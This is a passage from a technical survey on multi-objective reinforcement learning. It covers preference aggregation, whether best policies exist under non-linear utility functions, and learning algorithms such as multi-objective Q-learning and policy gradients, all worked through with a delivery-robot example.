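If each person's utility function is a weighted sum of the rewards, the designer can average their weights. This takes account of how strongly people feel, needs only one training run and agrees with Harsanyi's theorem. It makes most sense when people share a goal and differ only through error, since the errors tend to cancel out. But Vamplew and colleagues warn that a function meant to represent everybody may only represent the average and neglect minorities. Averaging also fails when people's preferences aren't linear. If ten employees all prefer Middle, no average of weights will select it, even though they would all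 vote for it.

Averaging also requires a common scale, which people's choices alone can't provide. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore lets people vote on policies, using only each person's ranking of them.

Even a small environment has too many policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues use volumes to rank them. They describe each policy by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. All the possible policies, including random ones, then form a solid shape. A policy's rank for one person is the fraction of the shape's volume filled by policies that person likes less. Under their version of the Borda count, the winner is the policy with the highest total rank across people.

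Suppose the robot chooses Fast, Middle or Careful each morning, possibly at random. A manager values only deliveries, and a tenant values only care. The table compares adding their scores with adding their ranks. The last column includes Reckless, worth (10, −8), as a fourth choice.

| Policy | Sum of scores | Sum, tenant's scores doubled | Sum of ranks | Sum of ranks, Reckless added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
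| Fast | 11 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Middle | 10 | 15 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Careful | 11 | 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even coin toss between Fast and Careful | 11 | 16.5 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The coin toss wins the vote, and doubling the tenant's scores doesn't affect the ranks. But adding Reckless still changes the result, as it did with range normalisation. Fast now looks less bad to the tenant, and the winner among all mixtures uses Fast on about 86% of days.

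Other voting rules protect minorities more directly. Under the proportional veto core, a group can block a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. With ten voters, each can rule out roughly the tenth of policies they like least. Quantile fairness seeks a policy that ranks reasonably high for every person, and it looked especially appealing in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments. Both rules can be computed efficiently, whereas the Borda count and approval voting are hard to compute in general and need a specialised solver.

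Adding people's scores is better than voting when the scores share a meaningful unit, such as days of illness, because a vote ignores how much is at stake. Voting is easier to defend when the scores come from separately fitted models, because their scales aren't comparable. Hayes and colleagues accept voting between people but object to treating one person's objectives as voters, because a voting rule can't represent how those objectives interact.

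## Checking that a best policy exists

A utility function can agree with every answer the owner gives and still have no best policy, meaning that for any policy the agent learns, another scores higher. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) studies which utility functions have a best policy in tasks with finitely many states and actions. It extends *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, from SER to ESR.

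### A function with no best policy

In the simplest counterexample, an agent makes a single choice between a reward of (1, 0) and a reward of (0, 1). The utility function is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is above zero

It could describe someone who cares mostly about the second objective but doesn't want the agent to neglect the first completely. Raising either score always raises the utility. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its average return is (p, 1 − p), and its utility under SER is 2 − p/2 when p is above zero and 1 when p is zero:

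| Chance of the first action | Utility |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 1.995 |
| 0.001 | 1.9995 |
| 0 | 1 |

Lowering p raises the utility until p reaches zero, where the bonus disappears. The utility can get arbitrarily close to 2, but no policy reaches it. A learning algorithm would keep lowering p, and if rounding turned p into zero, the utility would drop by half.

A designer could stop at p = 0.001, which is within 0.0005 of the limit. But the agent would then serve the first objective once in a thousand runs, which is probably not what the owner meant by avoiding neglect.

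The earlier paper used the same choice with a different utility function, 1/|x − y|, which is set to 0 when x and y are equal. Utility grows without limit as the agent approaches an even split. This function counts as increasing only because no available policy dominates another, whereas the newer function increases everywhere.

Ordinary specifications can have the same fault. When the delivery robot had to keep its average care score at 4 or more, its best mixture was Fast on two days out of three. If the owner instead asks for a score above 4, the robot has to choose Fast less than two-thirds of the time. It can always make more deliveries by moving closer to two-thirds, so no policy is best. A jump in the function is therefore harmless if the policy exactly at the jump gets the higher value.

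### Why continuous functions are safe from one starting state

Under SER, a continuous utility function, meaning one without jumps, always has a best policy from a given starting state. The agent doesn't need memory either. Some memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone and possibly at random, does as well as any other. The argument has three steps:

1. A policy's average return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. For any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same frequencies from that starting state, and therefore the same value vector.
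2. A finite task has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Their value vectors mark out the corners of a shape, and the points of that shape are exactly the value vectors the agent can achieve. The shape is compact, which means that it has a limited size and includes its own boundary.
3. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a compact shape reaches its highest value somewhere in the shape. A policy with that value vector is best.

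In the counterexample, the shape is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is compact, so only the jump in the function causes the problem.

Maximin, the Nash product, the Gini functions, the Chebyshev function and SFELLA are all continuous, so they pass this test. However, the best policy may have to be random. In the one-choice example, the best policy under maximin is an even coin toss. If the designer allows only deterministic memoryless policies, a best one always exists for a given starting state, whatever the utility function, because there are finitely many to compare. With the bonus function, the best such policy takes the first action, which is worth 1.5.

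The result also covers runs that begin in different states, if the designer judges a policy by its average return over those starting states. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this is equivalent to adding one artificial starting state that leads to each real one with the probability that a run begins there.

### Best from the start, but not from every state

With a single reward, a finite task always has a policy that is best from every state. Most non-linear utility functions don't guarantee that such a policy exists, even if they are smooth and increasing.

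Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with three states. In the first, the agent has only one action, which earns (1, 0) and leads to the second. There it chooses between action A, which earns (2, 20), and action B, which earns (3, 1). Both lead to the third state, where the run ends. The utility function is

u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20

The paper also considers a Chebyshev function with reference point (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19, where a lower distance is better.

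| Starting state | Action | Total reward | Utility | Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | (3, 20) | 4.16 | 0.5 |
| First | B | (4, 1) | 4.17 | 1.0 |
| Second | A | (2, 20) | 3.24 | 1.5 |
| Second | B | (3, 1) | 3.21 | 1.0 |

Under the smooth function, B is best from the first state and A is best from the second. The extra point from the first step changes the comparison because the curve gets steeper as x grows. Any random mixture of A and B scores below the better of the two actions.

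The Chebyshev function reverses the preferences, with A better from the first state and B better from the second. Here randomness does help, but it doesn't remove the conflict. From the first state, the agent should choose A with probability 3/4, which gives a distance of 0.25. From the second, it should choose A with probability 1/4, which gives a distance of 0.75.

### What happens when the agent re-plans

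Suppose the agent makes a plan in the first state, then plans again in the second and considers only future rewards. Under the smooth function, it plans to take B but switches to A, which lowers the utility slightly, from 4.17 to 4.16. Under the Chebyshev function, it lowers its chance of choosing A from 3/4 to 1/4, which triples the distance for the whole run from 0.25 to 0.75. Pitis's agent, which kept postponing work, also abandoned its plan, but it did so because its objectives had different discount factors.

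Rodriguez-Soto calls such plans contradictory and warns that most algorithms can't detect them, because the algorithms compare policies only by their value from the starting state. They give the same score to a policy that is best only from that state and one that is best from every state. They also rank the first policy above one that is slightly worse from the starting state but best from every other state.

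Whether this matters depends on how the robot will be used. If the owner judges whole days, the morning plan is right, and the robot should either keep to it or count the reward it has already received when it replans. If the robot may restart at noon and a new user judges only the afternoon, the conflict is real, and the designer has to decide whose judgement to use.

One family of functions avoids the conflict under SER. If u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, such as exp(2x + y), it ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does. The designer can then use the weighted sum as a single reward, and a deterministic memoryless policy is best from every state. Any policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach. The function u doesn't have to be smooth, and the paper's example includes a Cantor function, a continuous staircase with infinitely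 many steps.

But these functions lead to the same policies as weighted sums, so none of them would make the delivery robot choose Middle. The paper doesn't show that this is the only safe family, and finding a larger one remains an open problem. A function outside the family can also be safe in a particular task. For instance, with x + sin(y), the first action is best in the one-choice example.

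### What changes under ESR

ESR averages the utilities of individual runs, so the one-choice example now has a best policy. The first action has an average utility of 1.5 and the second has 1, and any mixture of the two falls between them, so the agent should always take the first.

To find an increasing function without a best policy, Rodriguez-Soto uses a run that never ends. At every step, the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The utility is x + y if both totals are above zero, and −1/(x + y) otherwise. The agent should take the first action once, but as late as possible:

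| Step at which the agent takes the first action | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 112.1 |
| 2 | 1,011.2 |
| 3 | 1,101.1 |
| Never | −0.0009 |

The utility approaches 1,111.1 without reaching it. Taking the first action with a small probability at every step leads to the same problem, because a smaller probability is always better as long as it is above zero.

For continuous utility functions, the paper argues that a memoryless best policy exists under ESR if memoryless policies can produce every possible return. It doesn't prove this assumption, and the conclusion can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the utility of each run is the smaller of its two discounted totals. The assumption holds here, because a memoryless agent that tosses a fair coin at every step can produce any possible return.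 Taking the first action once and the second from then on always gives a return of (1, 1), for a utility of 1. But a memoryless agent that takes the first action with probability p has an expected utility of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

A best policy still exists for a continuous utility function if the agent may use memory. Discounting shrinks the effect of distant choices, so policies that differ only far in the future have almost the same utility. This allows a compactness argument for policies with memory too.

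Under ESR, an increasing function of a weighted sum no longer guarantees a policy that is best from every state, even with a single reward. In the paper's example, the agent first earns 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. The utility of a total reward x equals x up to 10, rises steeply from 10 to 200 as x goes from 10 to 20, and equals 10x after that. From the start, the gamble gives a total of 40 or 20 and an expected utility of 300, while the certain option gives 290. From the second state, where the first 10 points are not counted, the gamble gives 155 and the certain option 181. The preference reverses because including those 10 points puts every possible total past the steep part of the curve.

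The table shows when each kind of function guarantees a best policy. "No" means only that some tasks have none.

| Utility function | SER, one starting state | SER, every state | ESR, one starting state | ESR, every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing function of a weighted sum | Yes | Yes | If continuous, with memory | No |
| Other continuous function | Yes | No | Yes, with memory | No |
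| Other increasing function with jumps | No | No | No | No |

### Preferences that no function can represent

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent a strict lexicographic order when scores vary continuously. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a full proof for agents that can choose at random.

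Suppose the owner puts care first, and care and task can each take any value in some range. Assume that a function u represents this order. At each level of care, the policies with the lowest and highest task scores have different utilities, so there is a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers) between those utilities. Every policy with more care ranks above every policy with less, so the gaps for different levels of care never overlap, and each level has its own fraction. But there are more levels of care than fractions, because all the fractions can be listed and the numbers in a range cannot. Therefore u cannot exist.

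A lexicographic order does have a best policy from every state, even though no function represents it. Rodriguez-Soto therefore suggests the weaker goal of finding a function that has the same best policies but may rank other policies differently. If the robot could choose among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the first objective taking priority, maximizing 10x + y would correctly give (1, 1), but the function would misrank some mixtures of the other options.

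According to the paper, such a function exists whenever the preference is complete and transitive and has a best policy at each state. The function in the proof assigns positive numbers to the best results and 0 to everything else. It is little help in training, because the designer must already know the best policies to define it, and the agent gets no signal that one poor policy is better than another.

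The claim also fails under ESR for some preferences, such as Diamond's preference for tossing a coin to decide who gets the single dose of medicine. Under ESR, the utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. Under SER, utility is a function of the average result, so it can rank the coin toss first.

### What different kinds of goals can express

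A designer generally can't avoid these problems by writing a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in trivial cases, this rules out lexicographic orders, maximin, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one objective subject to a limit on another. Maximin works, for example, if the same objective is lowest under every policy, because the designer can then use that objective alone.

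The theorem resembles Harsanyi's, but it considers only the gambles that policies can produce in the given environment. It concerns the ranking of all policies, so it doesn't rule out a best policy. For each deterministic memoryless policy, some single reward makes it best. Skalse and Abate focus on the ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

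They prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, the return from one must be a positive multiple of the return from the other, plus a constant. So no reward of this kind can produce a return that is the logarithm of another's. An exception is possible in a particular environment whose states reveal the whole past, but the designer must then know that environment in detail.

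Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying a goal by which rankings of memoryless policies each can express. SER can express every ranking that ESR can, and some that ESR can't. For example, ESR can't express the commuter's 75% punctuality target if exceeding it has no extra value. Under ESR, if being on time more often is better below 75%, it must also be better above 75%.

This result can require up to one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, so a task with 10 states and four actions could need 400. They also prove that under ESR a single reward can replace many, but only by giving every possible run a different return, which the utility function then decodes. This would rarely work in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision.

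Memory also changes the comparison. In the endless maximin example, the agent that takes the first action once and the agent that tosses an even coin at every step both average (1, 1). They take each action equally often after discounting, so SER must rank them equally, whatever rewards the designer sets for each step. ESR gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.5. Neither criterion can therefore express everything the other can when agents have memory.

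More expressive power isn't always useful. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of gambles over runs that ESR cannot express violates the continuity or independence axiom. Someone who accepts both axioms may have little reason to go beyond ESR. The researchers also suspect that no algorithm can efficiently optimise the most expressive kinds of goals in general.

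### A checklist for a proposed function

1. State whether the function applies to averages or to single runs, and whether the agent may use randomness and memory.
2. Look for jumps. At each one, check that a policy exactly on the boundary gets the higher value, for example by writing "at least 4" instead of "above 4", or replace the jump with a steep curve.
3. Under SER, check whether the function is an increasing function of a weighted sum. If it is, train on the weighted sum, which has the same best policies.
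4. Otherwise, pick a few states where the agent might restart or re-plan. Work out the best action there, first counting only future rewards and then counting the whole run. If the answers differ, ask the owner which one they want.
5. If the owner has a strict order of priorities, apply the order directly, or check that a substitute function selects the same policy in this task.
6. During training, watch for an action whose probability keeps shrinking, or that the agent keeps postponing, while the utility creeps up. If removing that action altogether makes the utility collapse, the function probably has no best policy.

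## Learning a policy for a non-linear utility function

When the utility function is non-linear, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can fail to find a best policy even if one exists. Most of these algorithms break a long task into single decisions, which works because rewards add up from one step to the next. Non-linear utility doesn't add up this way, so the designer may have to change what the agent remembers, what it estimates, or both.

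### Why the Bellman equation fails

With a single reward, an agent can judge a state by what it can still earn from there. The Bellman equation expresses this idea. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, write it as

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

The value of state s is the expected next reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Past rewards don't appear because they add the same amount to every option and so don't affect which is best.

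Under ESR, which applies the utility function u to each run's return, past rewards can change the best choice. Let **c** be the accrued reward, meaning the vector of rewards collected so far, and **f** the rewards still to come. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, point out that in general

max E[u(**c** + **f**)] ≠ u(**c**) + max E[u(**f**)]

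A two-step task shows why an agent may need to remember its past rewards when the utility function is non-linear. At the first step, the agent receives a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. At the second, it chooses one of the same two rewards. The utility of a run is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other one, so it always ends with (1, 1) and a utility of 1. An agent that doesn't remember it chooses (1, 0) with some fixed probability p. Its choice differs from the first reward half the time, whatever p is, so its average utility is 0.5.

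The gap between agents with and without memory widens with more objectives. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with n people, in which one person receives a reward by chance and the agent then rewards everyone except one. An agent with memory leaves out the person who already has a reward and scores 1, while an agent without memory averages 1/n, or 0.1 for ten people.

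Roijers and colleagues give a more practical example. An agent has to catch fish and gather wood before a feast, and grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood. At the river with five steps left, it should walk to the woods if it already has two fish, but keep fishing for another step or two if it has none. The best action therefore depends on how many fish it has already caught, even when its location and the time left are the same.

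An agent needs memory less often under SER, which applies the utility function to average returns. In the two-step task, an agent without memory can toss a coin at the second step. Its average return is (1, 1), so it scores 1 under SER. An agent that may randomise doesn't need the accrued reward in its state if the utility function is continuous and the starting state is fixed, although Mertens and colleagues write that SER requires it too. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated utility can't toss the coin, so it needs memory.

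*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that researchers may have concentrated on linear utility functions because the Bellman equation does not hold for non-linear ones.

### Adding the past to the state

The usual remedy is to include the accrued reward in the state. In the two-step task, the agent is then in a different state after a first reward of (1, 0) than after (0, 1), so it can learn a separate action for each.

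The state also has to include the time. In the fishing task, the time tells the agent how many steps remain. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that with discounting, the agent needs the time even when a run has no fixed end. If an agent can reach the same place with the same accrued reward after 5 steps or after 50, its future rewards count for much less after 50, which can change the best action. They suggest storing the current discount γᵗ instead of the step number t, because γᵗ stays between 0 and 1.

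This remedy can make the problem much larger. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each of three objectives. Each objective's total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, so there are up to 101³ = 1,030,301 possible accrued rewards. Few of these are possible early in a run, but there are still up to 25.5 million combinations of time and accrued reward at which the agent may have to act. A table needs an entry for each combination in every state of the original task. If rewards can take any value in a range, the accrued reward is continuous and no table can list all its values, as Kim and colleagues point out.

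A neural network can take the accrued reward as an input and generalise between similar totals. But it may generalise badly near a threshold in the utility function, where a tiny difference in the accrued reward can change which action is best.

### Multi-objective Q-learning

Q-learning is a common way to learn from trial and error. For each action in each state, the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow. The multi-objective version stores a vector **Q** with one number per objective. In the form given by Vamplew and colleagues, the agent repeats these steps:

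1. Observe the state, including the accrued reward **c** and the time t.
2. For each action a, estimate the return of the whole run as **c** + γᵗ**Q**(s, a).
3. Take the action whose estimated return has the highest utility, apart from occasional random actions to explore.
4. Receive the reward vector **r** and add γᵗ**r** to **c**.
5. Move **Q**(s, a) part of the way towards **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a*), where a* is the action that now looks best in the next state s′. The learning rate determines how far it moves.

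In the two-step task without discounting, an agent that has received (1, 0) estimates its final return as (2, 0) or (1, 1). These have utilities of 0 and 1, so it correctly chooses the second.

Fan and colleagues keep the table small by giving it entries only for the original states. Their agent still considers the accrued reward when it chooses an action, but its estimates assume that, from the next state on, it will ignore past rewards. In a simulated taxi task and a resource-gathering task, this agent achieved a higher Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the objectives, than optimizing the best weighted sum did. It also outperformed a version that ignored accrued reward when choosing actions.

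Fan and colleagues argue that the estimates always converge because each update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. But an update can push two tables much further apart when two actions have almost equal utility. Suppose the estimates for the next state's actions are (4, 1) and (1, 3.99) in one table, and (4, 1) and (1, 4.01) in another. No entry differs by more than 0.02, but the update uses (4, 1) from the first table and (1, 4.01) from the second. In any case, they don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

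### Averages that hide what happens in each run

Even the full version of Q-learning has a fault that Vamplew and colleagues call value function interference. A Q-value is an average of the returns that might follow, so the agent calculates the utility of that average, but ESR requires it to calculate the utility of each possible return and then average the results.

Their simplest example is a bandit, a task with a single choice between actions called arms. The utility function is

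u(x, y, z) = 2x − yz

where y and z are always negative. The better arm pays (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. But their average is (7, −3, −3), with a utility of only 14 − 9 = 5. The rival arm always pays (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. An agent with perfectly accurate averages therefore picks the rival and loses two points of utility every time. Adding the past to the state can't help, because there is no past at the first step.

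The researchers trained 100 agents for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, with 500 runs per agent. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one agent settled on the wrong arm. Higher rates sometimes worked because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome instead of the average, and either outcome has a utility near 9. Such high rates are unlikely to work in larger tasks with chance events.

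The same fault can appear in a task where nothing is random. In a second example, the agent first chooses between two rooms. One room offers (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. The best option in the other room is (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. Q-learning agents usually break ties at random, so the agent switches between the two tied options in the first room. Its estimate for that room becomes their average, (7, −3, −3), and it wrongly chooses the other room. This couldn't happen with a weighted sum, because the average of two tied vectors would have the same utility as each of them.

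Interference can also make an option look too good. Suppose the delivery robot starts each day by choosing between two floors. On the first it can only follow Middle, and on the second it can follow Fast or Careful. The owner judges each day by the Nash product of its scores, so Fast and Careful tie at 10. If the robot breaks the tie at random, it values the second floor at (5.5, 5.5), which has a product of 30.25. That is higher than Middle's 25, so the robot goes to the second floor every day and gets a product of only 10.

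A designer can reduce the problem with a fixed rule for ties. In the two-room task, always choosing the lower-numbered of the tied actions reduced the number of agents that ended with the wrong policy by 1,493, almost 30% of all agents trained. This rule favours the right room, but most of the benefit came from removing the randomness, since the opposite rule, which favours the wrong room, still prevented 1,385 failures.

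Some agents failed even with a fixed tie-breaking rule. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the action that looks best can keep changing while the estimates settle, which mixes the returns in the same way. When they lowered one of the tied rewards by just 0.0001, almost every agent found the best policy, even with random tie-breaking. In larger Q-learning systems based on neural networks, the action that looks best changes very often, so these systems may be especially vulnerable. However, these experiments used only small tables.

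### Q-learning when averages are the goal

Q-learning does not suit SER, even though Q-values are averages, because SER depends on the average over all runs, including those that never reach the agent's current state.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, it can take a safe but slow route, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The goal is to minimize the average time while completing at least 88% of trips. The best deterministic policy takes the direct route out and the safe route back, with a success rate of 90% and an average time of 14.5.

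The agent rarely finds this policy, for a reason that *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already identified. Once the agent has reached planet B, flying direct from there succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the target only if the agent ignores the 10% of ships that never arrived. The agent does ignore them, so it learns to fly direct on the way back and must take the safe route out to meet the target. This policy also succeeds 90% of the time, but its average time is 19.9.

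Ding and colleagues tried several remedies, with 20 agents for each:

| Method | Agents that found the best policy |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 |
| Q-learning with a learning rate that falls to zero | 0 |
| Penalty for a lost ship | 10 |
| Penalty for a lost ship, with a falling learning rate | 20 |
| Penalty for a lost ship, in a task with one extra state | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 |

Lowering the learning rate removed the noise from the estimates, but all 20 agents then settled on the slower policy. The penalty worked because it included the risk of the outward flight in the accrued reward, but it failed when the researchers added a stop on the direct route, so that a ship was lost after the stop instead of immediately.

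MOSS, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, also records how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in runs that don't reach that state. After a direct flight out, 90% of ships reach planet B, so the agent can work out that flying back directly gives an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while the safe route back gives 90%. Five of the 20 agents still ended with another policy.

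Another approach is to choose a complete plan at the start and treat it as one action. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) reports that this finds the best policy but doesn't scale. Space Traders has two states with three actions each, so there are only nine plans. With ten such states, there would be 59,049.

### Sensitivity to overestimation

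Q-learning also tends to overestimate future rewards. It updates its estimates using the action that looks best in the next state, and an action can look best because its estimate is too high. With a single reward or a weighted sum of rewards, this often does little harm, since adding the same amount to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

With a non-linear utility function, adding the same error to every score can change how the options rank. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants a care score of at least 4 and then as many deliveries as possible, which makes Middle the right choice. If the robot overestimates every score by 3, it estimates Fast at (13, 4) and Middle at (8, 8). Fast then appears to meet the threshold with more deliveries, so the robot chooses it.

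Vamplew and colleagues measured this effect with ten policies from a version of the submarine task, which trades treasure against time. They added errors to the true values of the policies and checked whether each utility function still selected the right one. They repeated this 1,000 times per function at each size of error, with randomly chosen weights or thresholds:

- When every value was too high by the same amount, the weighted sum made no mistakes. The thresholded rule made many even with small errors, and almost all its choices were wrong with large ones. The Chebyshev function, which measures distance from an ideal point, fell in between.
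- When the errors differed between policies, all three functions made more mistakes. The thresholded rule was still much less reliable than the weighted sum. The Chebyshev function chose wrongly more often than the weighted sum, but with large errors its mistakes cost slightly less, relative to the worst possible choice.

In one case, the time limit was 13 steps and a policy took 14. An error of 2.5 on both objectives moved this policy from eighth place to first. The researchers added the errors by hand, so the experiment shows how sensitive each function is to errors, but not how large the errors would be in real training.

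### Learning whole distributions or changes in utility

Vamplew and colleagues propose two ways to fix interference. One is for the agent to learn a distribution over return vectors instead of a single average. In the bandit, it would learn that the better arm returns (7, −1, −5) half the time and (7, −5, −1) the other half, and correctly calculate the arm's utility as ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. This takes more memory and data, and a distribution that overestimates the returns can still cross a threshold.

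The other option is to turn the vector rewards into a single reward that measures the change in utility. Without discounting, the reward for a step is

u(**c** + **r**) − u(**c**)

Over a run, the intermediate terms in these changes in utility cancel, so their sum is the utility of the final return minus the utility of having earned nothing, which is the same for every run. In the two-step task, after a first reward of (1, 0), picking (0, 1) earns 1 and picking (1, 0) earns 0. An ordinary algorithm can then maximise the total if the state includes the accrued reward and the time.

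This removes interference, because the agent averages utilities directly. Vamplew and colleagues think it may also reduce the damage from overestimation. But the agent no longer learns about each objective separately, so it can't switch to another utility function without retraining, and its estimates no longer show which objective a decision helped or harmed.

Kim and colleagues use the same kind of reward to train an agent only on recorded data. They point out that this reward gives the agent feedback throughout a run, whereas an earlier method gave the agent its utility only at the end.

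### Policy gradients for single runs

Policy-gradient methods avoid Q-values by adjusting the policy directly. After each run, the algorithm makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Roijers and colleagues adapted this to ESR with an algorithm called Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which minimises

−Σₜ u(**c**ₜ + **f**ₜ) × log π(aₜ | sₜ, **c**ₜ, t)

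Here **c**ₜ is the reward collected before step t, **f**ₜ is the reward from step t on, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. The algorithm applies the utility function to the actual return of each run before any averaging, so value function interference doesn't arise. In the bandit, every run with the better arm has a utility of 9, and the agent learns to prefer that arm.

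The researchers tested which parts of the formula matter by removing them, averaging over 16 repetitions. In the fishing task, agents that received their accrued reward as an input did much better than those that didn't. Agents trained with past rewards left out of the utility function learned slightly faster at first, but they soon stopped improving and EUPG slowly overtook them. In a random task with 100 states and four objectives, including past rewards in the utility function was essential, but giving them to the policy made little difference to the final result and slowed learning a little. A designer can therefore sometimes leave the accrued reward out of the policy's inputs, but has to test whether this is safe for the task.

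EUPG also has weaknesses. It gives every action in a run the same credit, including bad actions in a lucky run, because the past and future rewards always add up to the return of the whole run. It also needs new runs after each update. And if every early run has a utility of zero, which can easily happen when the utility function takes the lowest score, the agent has nothing to learn from.

An actor-critic method can reduce the noise by adding a critic, a second model that predicts what will follow, so that the algorithm can reward an action for doing better than expected. Under ESR, the critic has to predict more than an average return. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) describes MOCAC, whose critic learns a distribution over return vectors. The paper combines MOCAC with a method for choosing many actions at once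 to plan maintenance under a known non-linear utility function.

### Policy gradients for averages

Under SER, a critic that predicts averages is enough for a single decision. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) uses one that learns a vector **Q**(a) for each action. The policy then maximises

u(Σₐ π(a)**Q**(a))

Under maximin, this leads the robot to the even mix of Fast and Careful, which scores 5.5. Q-learning would pick one of the two and score 1. The formula works because it evaluates the mixture as a whole.

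For longer tasks, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the chain rule. If Jₘ is the policy's average return on objective m, the direction of improvement is

∇u(**J**) = Σₘ (∂u/∂Jₘ) × ∇Jₘ

Each update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step for a weighted sum, with weights equal to the current slopes of the utility function. Suppose the utility is the Nash product and the robot picks Fast on 80% of days, for an average of (8.2, 2.8). The slope is 2.8 for task and 8.2 for care, so the next step makes Careful more likely. The robot stops changing at an even split, where the slopes are equal, although no fixed weights would single out this mixture.

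The slopes depend on the average returns, and having to estimate those returns biases the slopes. Suppose the utility adds the logarithms of the scores, and the true average for care is 5, so the slope should be 1/5 = 0.2. If a small sample gives an estimate of 2 or 8 with equal probability, the estimate is right on average, but the average slope is (1/2 + 1/8) / 2 ≈ 0.31, so the agent gives care over 50% too much weight on average.

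Larger samples reduce the bias but take more data. Ganesh and Aggarwal show that the number of samples earlier policy-gradient methods needed to get within ε of the best utility grew as 1/ε⁴, so cutting the error to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many samples. With their method, the number grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so the same improvement takes only 100 times as many. The 1/ε² rate matches the best possible rate for a single reward.

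The method usually estimates the slopes from a small batch of runs and occasionally from a much larger one. It takes the difference between the slope estimated from the full batch and the slope estimated from half of it, then multiplies this difference by a factor that makes up for how rarely it draws a batch of that size. On average, this gives the same result as always using the largest batch, but with a fraction of the runs. If the utility function is smooth enough, the bias shrinks faster and the ordinary estimate achieves the same rate.

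*Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already improved on an older method by a factor of M/ε, where M is the number of objectives. It reduces the random variation in the gradient estimates.

These methods require changes to standard algorithms. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts two common actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, to vector rewards. If the policy and the critic share parts of a network, their updates must stay balanced in size, so the paper adjusts the critic's weight during training. It also discusses PopArt, a technique for predicting rewards whose scale is unknown or changes as the agent improves.

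### Which problems are easy to solve

SER is much easier than ESR when the designer knows how the environment works and the utility function is concave, as maximin and the logarithm are. Kim and colleagues describe how to find the best policy in this case without estimating Q-values at all:

1. Let d(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s.
2. Require that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, allowing for where runs start and end.
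3. Write each average return as the sum of d(s, a) times the reward for that action in that state.
4. Choose the frequencies that maximise the utility of these averages.
5. In each state, take each action in proportion to its frequency.

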